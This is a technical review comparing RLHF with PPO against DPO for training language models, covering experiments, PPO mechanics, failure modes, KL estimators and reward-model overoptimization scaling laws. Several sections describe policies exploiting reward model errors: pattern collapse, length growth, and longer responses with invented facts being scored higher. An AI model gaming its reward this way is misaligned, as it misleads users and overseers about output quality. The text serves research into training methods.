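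A reward model appears to help less without new responses. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trained policies entirely offline so that differences in their implicit rewards matched those of an explicit reward model. The results were similar to DPO's with unbiased preference data and significantly better with biased data, particularly when the researchers used a family of reward models to guard against errors. But with unbiased data, the reward model alone did not reproduce the large lead seen in summarization. That lead seems to require both a reward model and new responses for it to score, and PPO is only one way of combining them.

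## The case that DPO does as well and trains more stably

DPO's supporters want to remove the reward model and the sampling of new responses, the parts of RLHF that seem to give it its lead in summarization. Rafailov and colleagues argue that two methods with the same optimum should be judged by how easily they reach it, and that a single supervised loss reaches it more easily. DPO has no sampling loop, critic or separate reward model, and they report that it needed almost no tuning. Their default settings were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For summarization they changed only β, to 0.5.

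The three-response example illustrates the DPO paper's explanation of PPO's instability. At the optimum, the reward minus the KL penalty is 1.03 for every response. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies that number by the change in parameters that would make the sampled response more likely. Over many samples these updates cancel, because probabilities must sum to 1, but any one batch still moves the policy at random. Subtracting 1.03 from each value would remove this noise completely. PPO's critic has to estimate that number, β log Z, but it cancels out of the DPO loss. DPO's updates are noisy too, since judges disagree, but the weight on any pair never exceeds β.

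Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, agrees that DPO trains more stably but not that it does as well. The lecture also describes DPO as simpler and faster to iterate on, but with a slightly lower performance ceiling because a fixed dataset covers only some responses. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a variant, and concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

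### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive text, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons. In every pair, they labeled the continuation with the higher classifier score as preferred, so the labels had no noise.

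"Direct Preference Optimization" (Rafailov et al., 2023) compared PPO at four KL targets with DPO at four values of β, measuring reward and KL every 100 training steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL. It even beat PPO trained on the true reward from the sentiment classifier instead of a learned reward. No policy can earn more reward at a given KL than the exact solution of the RLHF objective, so PPO with the true reward must have fallen short of that solution, and reward model errors cannot explain why.

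The summarization experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of zero, PPO's best, where the model always picks its most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, DPO's win rate held up much better, while PPO's could fall to that of GPT-J before fine-tuning.

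Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time in a sample of 272, with a standard error of about three percentage points. On the same comparison, GPT-4 favoured DPO 54% of the time when the prompt specified a concise summary, but only 47% when it specified just the most important points. Human judges agreed with one another in 65% of cases, so many of the summaries must have been close in quality.

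The same policies then summarized news articles, which their preference training had not included. At temperature zero, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 26%. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, but these evidently did not help it enough to match DPO on this test.

The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the test set. It did about as well as best-of-n, which here meant sampling 128 responses and returning the one a reward model scored highest.

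### How strong the PPO baselines were

The obvious objection is that DPO beat poor implementations of PPO. The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO-trained model but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, partly because of the summarization results.

The PPO baseline for summarization also looks weak in retrospect. Using 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, Gao and colleagues reported a PPO win rate of 78% and Yun and colleagues reported 82%, far above the 57% reported in 2023. Their DPO win rates, 68% and 56%, fall on either side of the original 61%. The base models and evaluation details differ, so the comparison is loose, but PPO's results improved far more than DPO's.

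The sentiment experiment is harder to dismiss, because one version of PPO received the true reward and so could not have been harmed by a weak reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had also improved the public PPO code by normalizing rewards and tuning its settings. Even so, a better-tuned PPO might have come closer to the optimum. The experiments are good evidence that a capable team could get more from DPO than from the PPO code available in 2023, but weaker evidence of what PPO can achieve when experts tune it.

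### How a PPO run works

PPO treats a response as a series of decisions, one per token. The policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model gives each finished response a single score, which the training code assigns to the last token. Each token also receives a penalty of β · log(π(token) / π_ref(token)). At every position, the critic estimates V, the total reward still to come.

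As the response unfolds, the critic's estimate rises or falls. For token t, with reward r_t, the difference between what happened and what the critic expected is

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

The advantage of a token measures how much better it was than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO usually estimates it by adding up the differences from that token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

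A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose a three-token response scores 2 with no KL penalty, and the critic's estimates before each token are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The differences between successive values, ending with the score, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With λ = 0, these are also the advantages, so any error in the critic's estimates directly affects the update. With λ = 1, the advantages are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, which is the final score minus the critic's estimate at each position. The critic's errors then do less harm, but each token gets credit or blame for everything that followed it, including luck. Developers choose a value of λ between 0 and 1.

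The policy update uses the ratio ρ_t = π(token) / π_old(token), where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

With ε = 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective any further. This clipping keeps a lucky sample from changing the policy too much. The critic then learns by least squares to predict the rewards that followed, and the cycle repeats with new responses.

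Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round of updates but not how far it drifts in total, because each round starts from the policy produced by the last. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### How PPO runs go wrong

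A PPO run can fail even when its loss and reward curves look normal. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a basic version of PPO. The training losses converged and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. The problem was visible in three other metrics: the KL divergence from the starting policy rose, responses grew longer, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, so lower perplexity means more predictable output.

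Length growth often starts with the reward model. Zheng and colleagues examined the Chinese test pairs where their reward model's scores differed most from human preferences. In every pair, the model had scored the longer response higher, even though the longer responses often contained made-up facts. For example, one response to a question about the gymnast Zou Kai correctly gave his birthplace and titles, but a longer one with the wrong birthplace and an invented career scored higher. Ordinary accuracy checks may miss such weaknesses. A reward model trained for only 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass through the data, but using it for PPO gave unsatisfactory results.

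Noisy advantages are a separate problem. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) attributes PPO's instability to large swings in the average and range of the reward model's scores. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size gave much better results, but the model slowly deteriorated late in training. Once the scores stopped improving, the real differences between responses were small, and rescaling magnified the noise. The gradient stayed as large as before but became chaotic.

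Errors in the critic can end a run abruptly. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes runs in which the reward suddenly dropped and the model never recovered. The researchers suspected the critic, so they restarted it and gave it one iteration to adjust before updating the policy again. Training then reached a much higher reward, but still tended to collapse after another 10 to 20 iterations.

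PPO's settings affect all of these problems. In theory, a smaller KL coefficient β always allows a higher reward. The alignment-tax study saw this pattern between β = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the smallest value in its comparison. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, identifies the KL coefficient and the batch size as the most important settings for stable convergence, since larger batches average out more of the sampling noise. In its successful runs, KL usually fell in the second half of training as the penalty pulled the policy back, so a rising KL curve is not always a sign of trouble.

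*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists warning signs for reinforcement learning runs. The table below combines several of them with the failures above.

| Problem | Common causes | What the training curves show |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or oversized updates | Small batches, shifting reward scores, high learning rate | Gradient size stays at its permitted maximum |
| Critic error | Critic's estimates fall out of step with the policy | Reward drops suddenly and does not recover |
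| Reward exploitation | Reward model overrates certain patterns | Reward rises and losses look normal, while KL rises and perplexity falls |
| Length growth | Reward model favours long responses | Average length rises with reward |
| KL blow-up | High learning rate or small β | KL passes about 15, and reward may rise and then collapse |
| No learning | Low learning rate or an uninformative reward model | Reward stays near its starting value |

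DPO has no critic and no sampling noise, so it avoids some of these failures. It can still exploit errors in its implicit reward, and its logistic loss can cause other instabilities.

### Published recipes and simpler algorithms

RLHF's defenders reply that developers have learned to prevent many of these failures. Zheng and colleagues tested PPO's implementation choices one at a time and combined the useful ones into PPO-max. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread made little difference. Normalizing and clipping them helped, but some settings only delayed the collapse. Only penalties on KL or entropy, among the policy constraints they tried, kept training stable for long. They could train longer and on more data with PPO-max than with basic PPO.

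*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, lists eleven measures for stabilizing PPO. They include starting the critic from the reward model's weights, freezing the policy while the critic catches up, and giving the policy a lower learning rate than the critic. The length of the list supports the complaint that PPO has many parts to get right. Developers who use the library don't have to implement these measures themselves, but they may need different settings for a new model or dataset.

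Other researchers have removed the critic. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, that this saves the memory a large fourth model would need and makes advantages simpler to estimate. REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, takes the direction that makes each response more likely and multiplies it by the response's score, usually after subtracting a simple baseline from the score. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the best has an advantage of 3 − 5/3, or 1.33, the worst has −1.33, and the other two have zero.

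Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The same four scores give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 would give the same advantages, although the differences between those responses may be meaningless. GRPO can therefore magnify noise, as PPO with rescaled advantages can.

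These methods weaken the argument that training a critic makes RLHF unstable, which was central to Rafailov and colleagues' diagnosis. A group average estimates the expected score well enough and requires no training, only more samples per prompt. REBEL had already matched PPO in summarization without a critic. However, none of these methods prevents the policy from exploiting the reward model, and all still need a KL penalty or some other limit on drift.

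### Estimating the KL penalty

The KL penalty has been a source of instability itself, because many training libraries compute it in ways that produce the wrong updates. Developers have to estimate the reverse KL from samples. With q = π_ref(y) / π(y), the three common estimates for a sampled response are

k1 = −log q, k2 = ½ (log q)², k3 = q − 1 − log q

The table shows their values for the optimal policy in the three-response example.

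| Response | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.5 | −1.03 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Average over the policy's responses | | | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The true KL is 0.32, so k1 and k3 are correct on average and k2 is slightly too high. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

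A good estimate of the KL can still lead to a bad update. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers put a KL estimate into the loss and differentiate it automatically. This is generally wrong because changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs, and automatic differentiation of the estimate misses the second effect. They also point out that some implementations ignore the effect of early tokens on the KL of later ones.

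The correct update lowers the probability of each sampled response in proportion to log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is k1. Developers can get this update by subtracting β · k1 from the reward and treating it as a fixed number, as RLHF with PPO traditionally does. If they put k1 in the loss instead, the update lowers the probability of every sampled response with equal weight. These updates average to zero, so the penalty only adds noise.

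k3 causes different errors. In the loss, its gradient is on average that of the forward KL for each token, which is a different penalty but still holds the policy near the reference. In the reward, k3 can push the policy further from the reference. The optimal policy in the table gives A a much lower probability than the reference does. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives A a bonus of 1.03, which helps restore its probability, while subtracting k3 gives A a penalty of 0.77, which lowers it further.

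*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested these four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The training used RLOO with five responses per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate and position | Average effect for a one-token response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Penalizes reverse KL, as intended | Stable, with the best accuracy |
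| k1 in the loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Penalizes reverse KL but rewards forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Penalizes forward KL | Stable, with lower accuracy |

At β = 0.05, replacing k3 in the loss with k1 in the reward raised Qwen's accuracy by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Llama's accuracy rose by 16% and 4%, respectively. The popular GRPO algorithm normally puts k3 in the loss, which means many recent systems have used the less accurate of the two stable options.

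*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another remedy, an estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, its gradient is log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) times the direction that makes the response more likely, which is the correct update when the samples come from the current policy. If the samples come from an older version of the policy, all of these gradients become biased.

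Large training systems commonly generate responses and update the policy in parallel, so the policy trains on responses from older versions of itself. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle with responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss kept it stable.

This research supports the view that some of reinforcement learning's instability comes from fixable mistakes. It doesn't explain the weak results of the 2023 PPO baselines, because the objective Rafailov and colleagues describe already subtracts k1 from the reward. Shah and colleagues also scored answers by checking whether they were correct, rather than using a reward model learned from preferences. With such a model, the policy could still exploit the model's errors within its KL allowance, even if the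 penalty were computed perfectly.

### How far a policy can optimize a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of exploitation. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. In every case, the gold score rose at first and later fell, or rose much less than the smaller model predicted.

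Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, they found that the gold score under PPO followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n sampling, the formula was d · (a − b · d). The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at a KL of 7.4 and a gold score of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves it to a KL of 20 and a score of 1.79. Larger reward models had smaller values of b and almost the same a, so policies could optimize them further before quality fell.

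More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a stronger KL penalty made PPO settle at a lower KL, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to PPO's settings. It is compatible with the evidence from Zheng and colleagues that a KL penalty keeps long runs stable, because limiting how far the policy drifts can also keep it from collapsing. But it suggests that the penalty improves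 quality mainly by limiting that drift, which a developer could also do by testing checkpoints and choosing the best one.

DPO has no advantage over PPO on overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in PPO also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple rule for how their constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If a policy has a KL budget of K and learns from M comparisons, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

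s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reproduces the square-root growth that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw at low KL. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws improves only very slowly as their number grows. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by just 37%. A sensible KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

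They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold score, though log M itself fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, and did not train policies with PPO. The theoretical model behind the rule also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas real reward models generalize.

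The upper bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, with or without a reward model. In this theoretical setting, the same logarithmic limit therefore applies to RLHF and DPO, and they can differ in data efficiency only in how close they get to it.

### Why a better objective may give worse results

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the most direct evidence that RLHF is hard to optimize. They argue that preference data alone justify evaluating a model only by its win rate, which is how often judges prefer its responses to those of a chosen opponent, or by variants that stretch the scale of preference probabilities before averaging. RLHF directly maximizes one such variant if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the average reward then equals the average log-odds of winning, up to a constant.

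A lower DPO loss can accompany a lower win rate, since the policy may rank the stored preference pairs better while moving probability to bad responses outside them. Zhang and Ranganath show that the mismatch remains even when the pairs come from the current policy, because the logistic loss measures how accurately the policy predicts preferences, not how often its responses win. They therefore rank RLHF above DPO in theory, and DPO above supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

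Their experiments gave different results. They trained Pythia-2.8B on two dialogue datasets, using a model judge both to relabel the data and to measure win rates against the starting policy. This let them calculate the win rate each method's ideal solution would achieve. Supervised fine-tuning performed about as predicted, as did DPO when β was large, but RLHF fell well short. On the OpenAssistant dataset, RLHF's predicted win rate rises as β falls, but the measured rate was 58% at β = 1, 67% at 0.1, 64% at 0.01 and 62% at 0.001.

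To test whether errors in the reward model were responsible, Zhang and Ranganath gave PPO the judge's own preference probabilities. The results were worse, with win rates between 44% and 54% on the same dataset. Across all their variants of win-rate optimization, the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than did the accuracy of the preference model, β, or the scale of the preference probabilities. They conclude that how well an objective is optimized matters more than which of these objectives is chosen, and that the objectives that are better in theory are harder to optimize.

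In the test with the judge's own probabilities, PPO had to estimate each response's value by comparing it with one other randomly sampled response, whereas ordinary RLHF scores the response alone. The extra randomness may account for some of PPO's deficit, so the test does not isolate the effect of a better reward. All the runs also used a small model and one library's version of PPO. But the poor results at small β do not depend on the judge-probability test, and they are consistent with the 2023 sentiment experiment, in which PPO missed the optimum even with the true reward. Zhang and Ranganath advise developers to run RLHF with several random seeds, and to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate because the loss is an unreliable guide.

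## The case that the ranking depends on which model is too weak

Shi and colleagues first compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited labels and exact optimization, so any difference in results comes from what the reward model and the policy can express. They score the final policies on the KL-regularized objective that both methods share. Neither method is better in general. RLHF's performance drops when the reward model is too weak to express the true reward, and DPO's drops when the policy is too weak to express the optimal policy π⋆.

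### Four cases with unlimited labels

| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy adequate | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| Policy too weak | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

The tie is the familiar case in which both methods arrive at π⋆.

A small policy can illustrate the other cases. It has three possible responses, D, E and F, and one adjustable number, θ, between −2 and 2. Their probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response the same probability. Raising θ makes D more likely and lowering it makes E more likely, but no value of θ makes both more likely than F.

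Suppose that D and E each have a true reward of 12, F has a reward of 0, and β = 1. This policy is too weak, because π⋆ would give D and E almost half the probability each. With an adequate reward model, RLHF learns the rewards and looks for the best available θ. At θ = 2, the policy chooses D 87% of the time and F only 12%, for a score of 9.9 on the shared objective. The reference policy scores 8.0. (By symmetry, θ = −2 is equally good.)

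DPO doesn't move from the reference policy. Comparisons of D with F push θ up, comparisons of E with F push it down equally hard, and comparisons of D with E are split evenly, which holds θ at zero. Favouring D over E would not lower the reward, but the logistic loss penalises it as a wrong prediction.

Online DPO cannot close this gap. Shi and colleagues prove that it also ends at θ = 0 here, even with the PILAF sampler. PILAF draws some pairs of responses from the policy itself. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a version pulled closer to it. This mixture makes DPO's loss approximate the RLHF objective when the implicit rewards are nearly correct, but this policy cannot produce such rewards.

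Suppose instead that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, but the reward model must always score F halfway between D and E. The reward model's best fit to the same choices gives all three responses the same score. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimize and returns the reference policy, which scores 8.0. DPO fits the policy to the choices without a reward model and reaches π⋆, which scores 11.6.

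When both models are too weak, the outcome depends on how their limits compare. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit rewards, both methods minimize the same logistic loss over the same set of functions, so they learn the same reward and end with the same policy. Online DPO can then beat both. If D, E and F have rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the one-number limit applies to both models, RLHF and offline DPO settle at θ ≈ 0.76 and score 15.6, while online DPO reaches θ = 2 and scores 20.3. Online DPO does better because comparisons of E with F, which push θ down, become rare as the policy learns to favour D. This comparison somewhat favours online DPO, because RLHF could also collect new labels but here fits its reward model only once, to responses from the reference policy.

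When the reward model and the policy differ in flexibility, either RLHF or DPO can win, regardless of which model is more flexible. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the reward model can express only a single, wrong reward, but that reward happens to push the policy in a useful direction, and RLHF wins by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, a flexible reward model exaggerates the advantage of the good responses, so RLHF moves the policy too far and DPO wins, though only by about 0.000005. These examples prove that either order is possible, but they don't show how large the difference would be in practice.

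In all four cases, each method ends with the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the ranking depends on whether RLHF's explicit reward or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the true reward.

### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) with three random seeds. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related questions with preference labels. A public reward model trained to recognize harmless responses served as the true reward. All four tests compared RLHF with online DPO and did not include the offline method.

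| Case | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | Train the whole policy and give RLHF the true reward | RLHF's advantage grew with the scale of the rewards |
| Policy too weak | Freeze the first half of the policy's layers | RLHF did better |
| Reward model too weak | Train only the reward model's last block and output layer | Online DPO did better |
| Both too weak | Apply both restrictions | Online DPO did better |

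The first result does not contradict the predicted tie, because online DPO's loss only approximates the RLHF objective, and the approximation can get worse as differences in reward grow. The researchers tested this by multiplying the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4.

The results with a weak reward model are harder to interpret. The researchers trained online DPO on exact choice probabilities, computed from the true reward for the policy's own responses. They trained RLHF's weak reward model on about 9,000 stored pairs, whose labels came from the dataset rather than the true reward. DPO therefore had both better information and a more flexible model, and either could explain why it won. The RLHF runs also used a least-squares update similar to REBEL's instead of PPO, and the researchers did little tuning. The results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show how often a weak reward model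 decides the outcome in larger systems.

Shi and colleagues also cite the original DPO paper's sentiment experiment as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak, but in that experiment DPO beat even PPO with the true reward.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already analyzed weak reward models in a simpler setting. Their reward models are weighted sums of fixed features, and their policies compute log-probabilities from a similar sum. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the best reward model is wrong by at most ε on any response, their bound on RLHF's loss of reward includes a term of 2ε, however many labels RLHF receives. With ε = 0.05, that term allows a loss of 0.1.

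For DPO, the corresponding term is the smaller of 2ε and a quantity proportional to

β · KL(π_best ‖ π⋆)

where π_best is the best policy the model can express. If developers reduce β in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows, this term shrinks towards zero. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO benefits from bypassing the reward model.

However, they assume that the policy is strong enough to express π⋆, in which case π_best equals π⋆ and the extra term is already zero. Reducing β makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because π⋆ becomes more extreme while their theory limits the size of the policy's parameters. The bounds are also upper limits, so they don't prove that RLHF suffers the permanent loss. The example in which the reward model scored D, E and F equally does show such a loss.

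The Bradley-Terry model can be wrong too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers judges who choose at random in a fraction γ of comparisons. With γ = 0.1, a true reward gap of 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 1.68 without random judgements, so DPO underestimates the gap. The paper derives an error proportional to γ for DPO, but only to γ² for RLHF with a sufficiently flexible reward model. Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the reward model's error is already that small. An ordinary flexible reward model fitted to the same choices with the same logistic loss would also learn a gap of 1.68. The paper finds that both methods deteriorate at similar rates if the reward model isn't flexible enough.

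A poor reference policy can also cause problems. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO's derivation implicitly requires the optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requirement fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough. In the earlier example with β = 5, the optimal policy still favours the worst response, A, over the best, C. But this alone does not distinguish RLHF from DPO. With unlimited comparisons of all three responses, an unrestricted DPO policy would reach the same probabilities, because its loss depends on changes from the reference policy.

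### How DPO can lower the reward

DPO did no harm in the example where it stayed at θ = 0, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it can make a weak policy worse than the reference, even with unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Their example uses the same one-number policy, with true rewards of 2 for D, 3 for E and 1 for F. The reference policy has an expected reward of 2.00.

Suppose almost all labels compare D with F, whose true rewards differ by 1. The policy's implicit rewards for D and F differ by βθ, so DPO matches the judges when βθ = 1. With β = 10, this gives θ = 0.1. But the policy can favour D over F only by making E, the best response, less likely, so the expected reward falls to about 1.97.

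RLHF with an accurate reward model moves the other way. For a large β, the best policy stays close to the reference, and the best θ is approximately

θ = Cov(r, f) / (β · Var(f))

Here f = (1, −1, 0) lists how D, E and F respond to θ. Under the reference policy's probabilities, the covariance is −1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so θ is near −0.05 and the expected reward rises to about 2.02. Gopalan and colleagues identify this as a natural-gradient step, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

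DPO's result depends heavily on which pairs people label. The table shows this for β = 10.

| Training | θ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly D against F | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| DPO, mostly D against E | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| DPO, mostly E against F | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

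Labels that mostly compare E with F raise the expected reward the most, but they move the policy about four times as far as RLHF does, so the KL penalty exceeds the gain.

Gopalan and colleagues prove a general result that explains the table. Among all the implicit rewards that the policy can express, DPO selects the one that minimizes

sum over all pairs of (number of labels) × KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities)

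They describe this as a weighted projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express. If the true reward is in that set, the minimum of the sum is zero and the weights make no difference. If it isn't, the policy must get some choices wrong, and the label counts determine which mistakes add the most to the sum. In the example, the expressible implicit rewards have the form (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant. No value of θ can fit all three comparisons, so DPO fits the pair with the most labels.

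The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, so poor coverage is not the cause. More labels in the same proportions would not help.

Label counts can matter even when the policy isn't weak. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives DPO's solution for an unrestricted policy and any fixed pattern of preferences. DPO's loss weights each pair by how often the sampler selects the two responses. These weights can affect the solution unless people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which case an unrestricted policy can fit every pair regardless of the weights.

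Reward models have the same vulnerability, because they minimize the same loss over the rewards they can express. A reward model with the same one-number limit as the policy would also score D above E, and RLHF would also end at 1.97. The favourable result for RLHF in the table therefore requires a reward model more flexible than the policy. It also requires enough labels involving E, because if every label compared D with F, even a perfectly flexible reward model would have no information about E.

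### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified method that should approach the RLHF solution without a separate reward model. The true rewards for D, E and F (2, 3 and 1) are the sum of two parts, (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 1). The first part is the implicit reward of the RLHF solution at θ = −0.05. The second is the same for D and E, so it doesn't affect RLHF's choice of θ near the reference policy. But DPO has to use θ to fit D's advantage over F, which pushes θ the wrong way.

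AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. It restricts the offsets to patterns like (2.5, 2.5, 1), which don't affect the RLHF solution. The offsets can then account for D's advantage over F, so θ can settle near −0.05. With n labelled pairs, AuxDPO learns 2n offsets alongside the policy's parameters.

In a simulation with 50 comparisons of D with F and five of each other pair, DPO lowered the expected reward by about 0.11 and AuxDPO raised it by 0.20. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised it by 0.17 and AuxDPO by 0.20. Both results use β = 1, where the exact RLHF solution is close to θ = −1 and would raise the expected reward by about 0.42. AuxDPO stopped at θ = −0.5 because its derivation approximates RLHF for policies near the reference, and policies stay that close only when β is large.

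AuxDPO also did well on language models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used UltraFeedback as the training data in one experiment and pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro itself in the other. They also tested IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that encourages higher probabilities for preferred responses. The original model's accuracy was 25.4%.

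| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback (%) | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

The researchers also measured how often models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO on this measure for all three models tested, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B. AuxDPO was also significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which should leave the policy least able to express its target.

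None of the language-model experiments included RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches it. The reason for the gains is also uncertain. In the theory, the offsets cover every possible response and must satisfy an exact constraint. In practice, each batch contains only a few responses and the model has billions of parameters, so generally only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. For large models, AuxDPO therefore uses a soft penalty and an extra term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets may be correcting for a weak policy, but they could also help by absorbing noise in individual labels. AuxDPO also used more memory with the 8-billion-parameter model, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

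### Which case real training resembles

Shi and colleagues argue that, at the same size, a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too weak. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose one token at a time, and the value of an early token depends on what may follow. For a token that doesn't end the response, the optimal policy has to account for

q(token) = β log( average of exp(q(next token) / β) )

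where the average is over next tokens from the reference policy. For the last token, q is simply the reward of the finished response.

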